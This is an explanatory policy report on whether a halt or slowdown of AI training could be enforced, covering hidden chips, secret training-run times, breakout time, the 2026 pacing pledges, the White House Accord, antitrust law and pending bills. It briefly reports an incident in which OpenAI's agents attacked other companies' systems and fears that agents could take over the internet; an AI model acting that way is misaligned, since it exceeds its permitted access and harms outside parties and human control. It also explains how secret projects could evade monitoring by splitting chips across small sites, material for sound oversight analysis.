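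An owner can be missing from a public database without hiding anything. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership says that the unlisted owners include smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own models, and national laboratories. One of those cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of active data-centre capacity. Accounting errors can also be as large as the gap. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the researchers removed about a million H100-equivalents from the unlisted group because they had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips.

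Smuggling is better evidence that a gap of this size could matter. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be around a third of China's total. The interval is wide mostly because so little is known about undetected smuggling.

A million H100-equivalents would be very hard to hide in one building. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has 1.475 million and draws 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. But a million could be split across a hundred sites of 10,000, each near the limit of what satellites can recognise.

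In about a year, Epoch AI, a small group using satellite photographs, permits and news reports, roughly tripled the share of global AI computing power it had located. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the total. Its *AI data centers* page gives 44% across 86 sites for September 2026, and its *Methodology* gives 46% for 3 December, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%. Epoch AI looks for large sites first, however, and warns that those below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. An official search with access to sales records could find more, but the last few per cent would probably be in the smallest sites, which are the hardest to find.

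The AI Futures Project's forecasters are more optimistic about such a search. Their Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports their estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They expect that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. But 1.5% of today's stock is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which could repeat GPT-4's training run in two days if they were all in one place. The estimate therefore supports a halt meant to prevent superintelligence much better than one set at GPT-4's level. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the forecasters say that they remain substantially uncertain about secret projects and that team members had different intuitions.

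### How long a secret training run would take

The time a training run takes depends on the training compute it needs, F, the number of chips, N, and the speed each chip sustains, r:

time = F / (N × r)

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about 61 days to complete GPT-4's original training run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table gives the times for other sites. It also covers a run the size of Grok-3's (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP) and a new GPT-4-level model, assuming that better methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year since GPT-4's release.

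| H100s at the site | Approximate power | GPT-4-level model, methods of December 2026 | GPT-4's original run | Run the size of Grok-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 months | 17 years | 360 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 days | 20 months | 36 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1 day | 61 days | 3.6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Under a day | 6 days | 4 months |

These times cover only the final run. Denain and Wu's figures for three companies imply that all the research computing takes four to ten times as much computing as the final run alone. If a secret project had to do it all on its own 10,000 chips, GPT-4's 61 days would become roughly eight to 20 months. A team repeating a known method would need fewer experiments, and it could have done some of them before the pause began.

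Suppose governments limit training runs to GPT-4's compute for six months, as the 2023 letter proposed. A secret project could finish a run of that size in that time on about 3,300 H100s, which would draw around 3.3 MW, roughly as much power as the largest site that Clymer's program missed. Satellites alone therefore could not enforce the limit. Better methods have also made a run of that size more valuable. For example, 10,000 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matches GPT-5, in about four weeks.

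A halt defined by GPT-4's capability would be even harder to police. If the compute needed to train such a model falls threefold each year, 100 chips could do it in about three months, at a site satellites couldn't distinguish from an ordinary business. Those chips would cost around $3 million at the price Scher and colleagues gave for small clusters. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants, and would have thousands of potential violators to consider.

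A halt at the frontier is much easier to enforce at first. A secret project would need about 73,000 H100s to complete a run the size of Grok-3's within six months. These would cost over $2 billion and draw more than 70 MW. Few organisations could afford that, and a site of this size would be conspicuous, even in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an open-source study of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Grok-3 dates from early 2025, and matching today's best models may take a larger run. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in two of the proposed treaties, would take about eight years on 10,000 H100s.

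This advantage fades if research continues. If research cuts the compute needed to a third each year, a project that began two years into the halt could match Grok-3 with a ninth of the original compute. With 10,000 chips, that would take about five months, down from 3.6 years at the start of the halt. A halt at the frontier would then face the same difficulty as a halt at GPT-4's compute does now. *Introducing Plan A* warns that agreements between governments that distrust each other become impossible once people can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

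### Breakout time

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb, even if it decided to break the agreement. This interval, called the breakout time, was meant to give other countries time to discover the breach and respond. A proposal published in September 2026 would apply the same idea to an AI pause.

Under the proposal, governments would first decide which capabilities are gravely dangerous, such as the ability to take control from humans or help individuals carry out a mass-casualty attack. They would then set the limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted model would still need two to three years to reach those capabilities. AI progress is hard to predict, and existing models speed up work on their successors, so the target includes a wide margin in the hope that the team would actually need at least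 a year.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each organisation fewer chips. They could also change the limits later. For example, if someone published a much more efficient training method, governments might order developers to delete the most capable permitted model and go back to an earlier one.

Suppose inspectors might miss a site with 10,000 H100s. Under the formula for training time, keeping that site two years away from a forbidden level would require the remaining training to take at least 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 12 times GPT-4's compute. If methods then improved threefold in a year, a project that started at the end of that year would need only eight months, so a fixed limit would soon stop providing two years of protection.

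The target breakout time may already be out of reach without drastic measures. In September, the proposal's author believed that AI able to improve itself without human help was only one to two years away at the current rate of progress, and suggested deleting the most capable models, including GPT-6. But the author also estimated that the best open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, were only six to eight months behind. Deleting the leading models would therefore add at most six to eight months to the breakout time, and governments would have to gain the rest by restricting chips and research.

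Breakout time is also much harder to measure for AI than for a bomb. Inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium and calculate how much more work a bomb required. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much more training would make a model dangerous. Two governments could disagree about whether the same model was six months or six years from being dangerous, and the one with more to lose from a lower limit would have a reason to argue for six years.

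The proposal also mentions two simpler ways to stop at the current frontier, but describes both as inferior to a limit based on breakout time. Governments could freeze each company at its present level, or let the companies behind catch up with the leader and then stop. Governments would face the same choice under a limit based on breakout time, because some developers would be below it when the halt began.

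Freezing each company at its current level keeps the number of developers at the limit small. But it requires a separate limit for each company, and those that are behind would have to accept a permanent disadvantage. A freeze that began in mid-July 2026 would have held Google below Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with far less computing power. It would also have preserved the overall American lead, giving China a reason to refuse.

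Letting the followers catch up means one limit for everyone, which is simpler to write and easier for China to accept. But in June 2026 nine developers were within about a year of the leader, so all nine might reach the limit in the first year of a halt. The leader's breakout time would be no shorter than before, but inspectors would have to watch nine developers at the limit. If the agreement collapsed, all nine could resume the race from the same point. The United States would also have given up its lead to get the agreement.

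## What happened when the leading developers tried to slow down in 2026

No government has yet tried to enforce a halt on AI training. The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and, three months later, the heads of four leading developers called for pacing, which means slowing capability improvements without stopping training. Pacing sets a company back less than a pause would, so rivals should find it easier to agree on, but it is harder to check.

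### From the June order to the September plan

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because they thought its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. The administration imposed these restrictions without a new law and with few published rules, but it did not stop either company from training new models.

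Amodei proposed slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. He also cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet.

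Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace and immediately committed Anthropic to it. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones.

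Amodei expected the third step to be the hardest and ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. He thought governments could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pause hardest of all. He also wrote that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

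Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders answered within nine hours. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

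Musk and Hassabis endorsed the plan without making specific commitments. Altman went further, saying that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators and that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. He told the laboratories to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, according to the news aggregator Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

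Four people were able to speak for most of the American AI frontier in a single day, which would have been nearly impossible with fifty developers. This is good evidence that a small group can find a common position quickly. But none of the four named a rate of progress, a starting date or a penalty, so it was unclear what would break the agreement. David Sacks, a former Trump official who still advises the White House, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their proposal was just another attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

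### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He claimed in a post that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres was pleasing only China, according to The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026). In the same post he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, as Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* reports, and he cited Amodei as someone his administration had stopped. The June order gave some support to his claim of power over the companies.

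China objected for a different reason. Amodei had asked the United States to cooperate with China on pacing while continuing to deny it the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), and a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against fearmongering and confrontation. The chip controls preserve the lead that would let American companies slow down safely, but they also undermine the cooperation Amodei wants by making it easy for Beijing to present the whole plan as containment.

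European governments were no more supportive. They said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Amodei had not proposed a halt, but their answer suggests they would have rejected one.

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it in his second essay. The hotline does not limit anyone's training, but it would give two governments that distrust each other a way to discuss a suspected breach if they ever agreed on a limit.

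### The Accord, the second essay and the December deadlines

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor does the same, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both.

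None of these four layers limits how fast a company may train or improve its models. The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which they could later use in an agreement about pace.

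In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from voluntary promises to law. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. According to Freedom Bunker, the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give humans time to study each model before it influenced its successor.

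Anthropic adopted a shorter version by itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The company also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It put new frontier releases on hold until it was better at detecting misuse, and it moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security.

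Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also wrote that it was imperative to continue building smarter AI. So as December began, the heads of the two highest-ranked developers were both asking for limits, Amodei on the speed at which AI improves itself and OpenAI's leaders on how far AI gets ahead of people.

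On 3 December the administration met the six companies and set dates for carrying out the Accord. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of its board "will aim" to review its compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These are the first deadlines that would let an outsider identify a broken promise under the Accord. A company that misses them faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty.

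### Whether anything slowed

Public releases show no slowing. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and by 18 November Google had released four Gemini 4 models. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Moonshot, which had made no promise to slow down, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

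Releases are an imperfect measure, because developers had trained some of these models before September. A delay to a training run planned for November would affect only models due in 2027. Withholding a finished model slows its spread but may not slow research, since the developer can still use it internally. According to people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies already had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones.

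The best available evidence suggests that AI development was accelerating. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the increase came from AI doing AI research. The comparison doesn't isolate the weeks after 12 September, so Anthropic might have accelerated even more without its new restrictions. Altman's definition of pacing, slower than AI progress otherwise could be, is hard to test for a similar reason, because an inspector would have to know how fast a company would have gone without pacing.

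Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Sceptics noticed that Anthropic's late-October prospectus for its stock market listing had disclosed a delay of more than a month and described it as a measure against theft of the model's parameters. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed for security anyway.

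Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, while the legal version would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

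### Why rivals may not lawfully agree

American competition law may explain why the firmest steps since September have been unilateral. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that no justification is considered. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

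An appeal to safety might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of up to three times the harm.

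The features that make a pause enforceable also increase its legal risk. Felstead applies the law to Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing to enforce. A contract with monitoring and penalties is much more likely to hold, but it is also the clearest evidence of an unlawful agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are somewhat easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A law that required developers to stop would largely remove this risk, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

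On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made their agreement largely on 12 September, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the July statement by laboratory staff as an early sign of coordination. They object only to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself.

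The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and four public statements without terms may not amount to one. The lack of terms left nothing to enforce, but it may also help the companies in court. Even if the case fails, it gives them a reason to keep any future plan equally vague.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to begin work on safety. They may both be right. A company needs no waiver to hire evaluators or delay its own model, but it might need one to agree with Google on when both would stop.

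Other experts and competitors were wary of a waiver. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and prefers guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on which safety agreements they would judge under the rule of reason. The two agencies had already opened an inquiry into such guidance. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a small group of companies with the same commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". His worry is more serious when there are few developers, because customers of four companies that slow down together have few alternatives.

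### Which developers are outside the Accord

All five American companies among the nine strongest developers of June 2026 signed the Accord, and none of the four Chinese ones did. Its six signatures would help considerably if the purpose were to restrain the most advanced models for a few months.

The share of developers that signed is much smaller when less advanced ones are included. Of the twelve developers that had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP or more by mid-2025, six signed. Inflection, Mistral, Z.ai, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco did not. At least 21 organisations have now passed the original GPT-4, so at least 15 of them have not signed. They include Cohere, whose chief executive objected that the rules would come from a handful of laboratories in one country. Start-ups such as Thinking Machines Lab did not sign either.

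Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own three of the five largest American data-centre fleets, did not sign either. They could rent chips to a developer that wanted to go faster than the signatories. Nvidia did sign, but the Accord's four layers apply to the models a company builds, so they place no condition on the chips it sells.

Open-weight models are the hardest to include in a slowdown. Chinese laboratories published new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and American companies have come to rely on them because they are cheap. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) notes that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft both favour open weights, and that many American businesses might revolt if Chinese models were restricted. If the signatories slowed down, these companies would have even more reason to use models from developers that had not.

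### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

Many critics think the leading companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules on frontier AI would burden newcomers more than established companies, and that pacing would let loss-making developers cut their spending on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. It also argues that an agreement with China would restrain the makers of cheap open-weight models, who threaten Anthropic's business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but says that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them if they become inconvenient.

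Amodei's proposed speed limit partly answers this charge. Anthropic's own waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and if the law used the same test, the leader would have to wait while a follower did not. Leads rarely exceed a few months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a large part of one. A start-up far behind the frontier would not be affected until it caught up. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably want the opposite.

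Anthropic's lobbying fits the critics' account better. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and wrote that it arguably made keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. The second essay, six weeks later, proposed more than the draft did. Either Anthropic changed its mind under criticism or its public and private positions differed. Either way, a rival would be unwise to rely on its word alone.

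The charge matters to enforcement whether or not it is fair. A rule can help Anthropic and still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but competitors who believe it is a trap will resist it and refuse to admit inspectors. The American Conservative criticizes open books at AI companies by comparing the companies to American railways, which once lobbied for published rates so that members of their cartel could catch one another giving discounts. But the example also shows that openness helps competitors keep an agreement, and a pause would need the same openness for a better purpose.

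### Who would check

The evaluators' independence is the weakest part of Amodei's first step. He named METR as a possible evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the American Conservative reports that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a financial reason not to upset Anthropic.

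Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf rejects the comparison because bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff around them would also be tempted to apply for jobs at the company. Nobody has shown that this is happening at Anthropic, but the incentives are clear enough that a competitor would want someone else to choose and pay the evaluators.

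Evaluators have already received less access than promised. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in and are doing useful work with them, but have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. When METR published its finding about Anthropic's pace, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Rivals therefore had to trust METR's judgement without seeing what it was based on. That might be acceptable if every company had agreed on the evaluator, but the Accord lets each company hire a different one.

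A halt would make the evaluators' job simpler, because they would only have to establish whether a company was carrying out a forbidden training run. Someone working on site with access to the computing records could probably do that. But no evaluator works inside the companies that did not sign, and an evaluator who finds a breach can only report it.

### What the bills would let the government stop

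Members of Congress have proposed giving officials more power than that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026) describes several others, two of which would let officials stop AI systems or their development.

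| Bill | What the government could stop | Power over the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Models that the regulator finds dangerous | None, and no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model without approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The release of an unacceptably dangerous model | Limits on the growth of capabilities or of the inputs used to develop them |
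| AI Kill Switch Act | Models that threaten catastrophic harm | Temporary slowdowns in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently | A pause in advanced AI development until a new department sets safeguards |

The first two bills would apply mainly to the release of models, as the administration's action in June did. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into a formal licensing system. That would help prevent misuse by the public, but a developer could still train a model, use it internally and build the next one with it.

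The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even internal use, which answers Karpf's objection about who sends the evaluators. Officials could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would let them forbid companies to automate it fully. By limiting inputs such as computing power, they could cap the size of training runs, which would amount to a halt above the cap. But apart from emergency orders, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, or in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

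Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would order the kind of moratorium the 2023 letter asked for. Sanders had replied to Amodei's first essay that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off. Under his bill, the small number of American developers would be easy to stop, since officials know who they are and a court could punish them severely. Neither his bill nor any of the others would stop Moonshot or DeepSeek.

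None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas a final bill should contain. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so public opinion is probably not the main obstacle. Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
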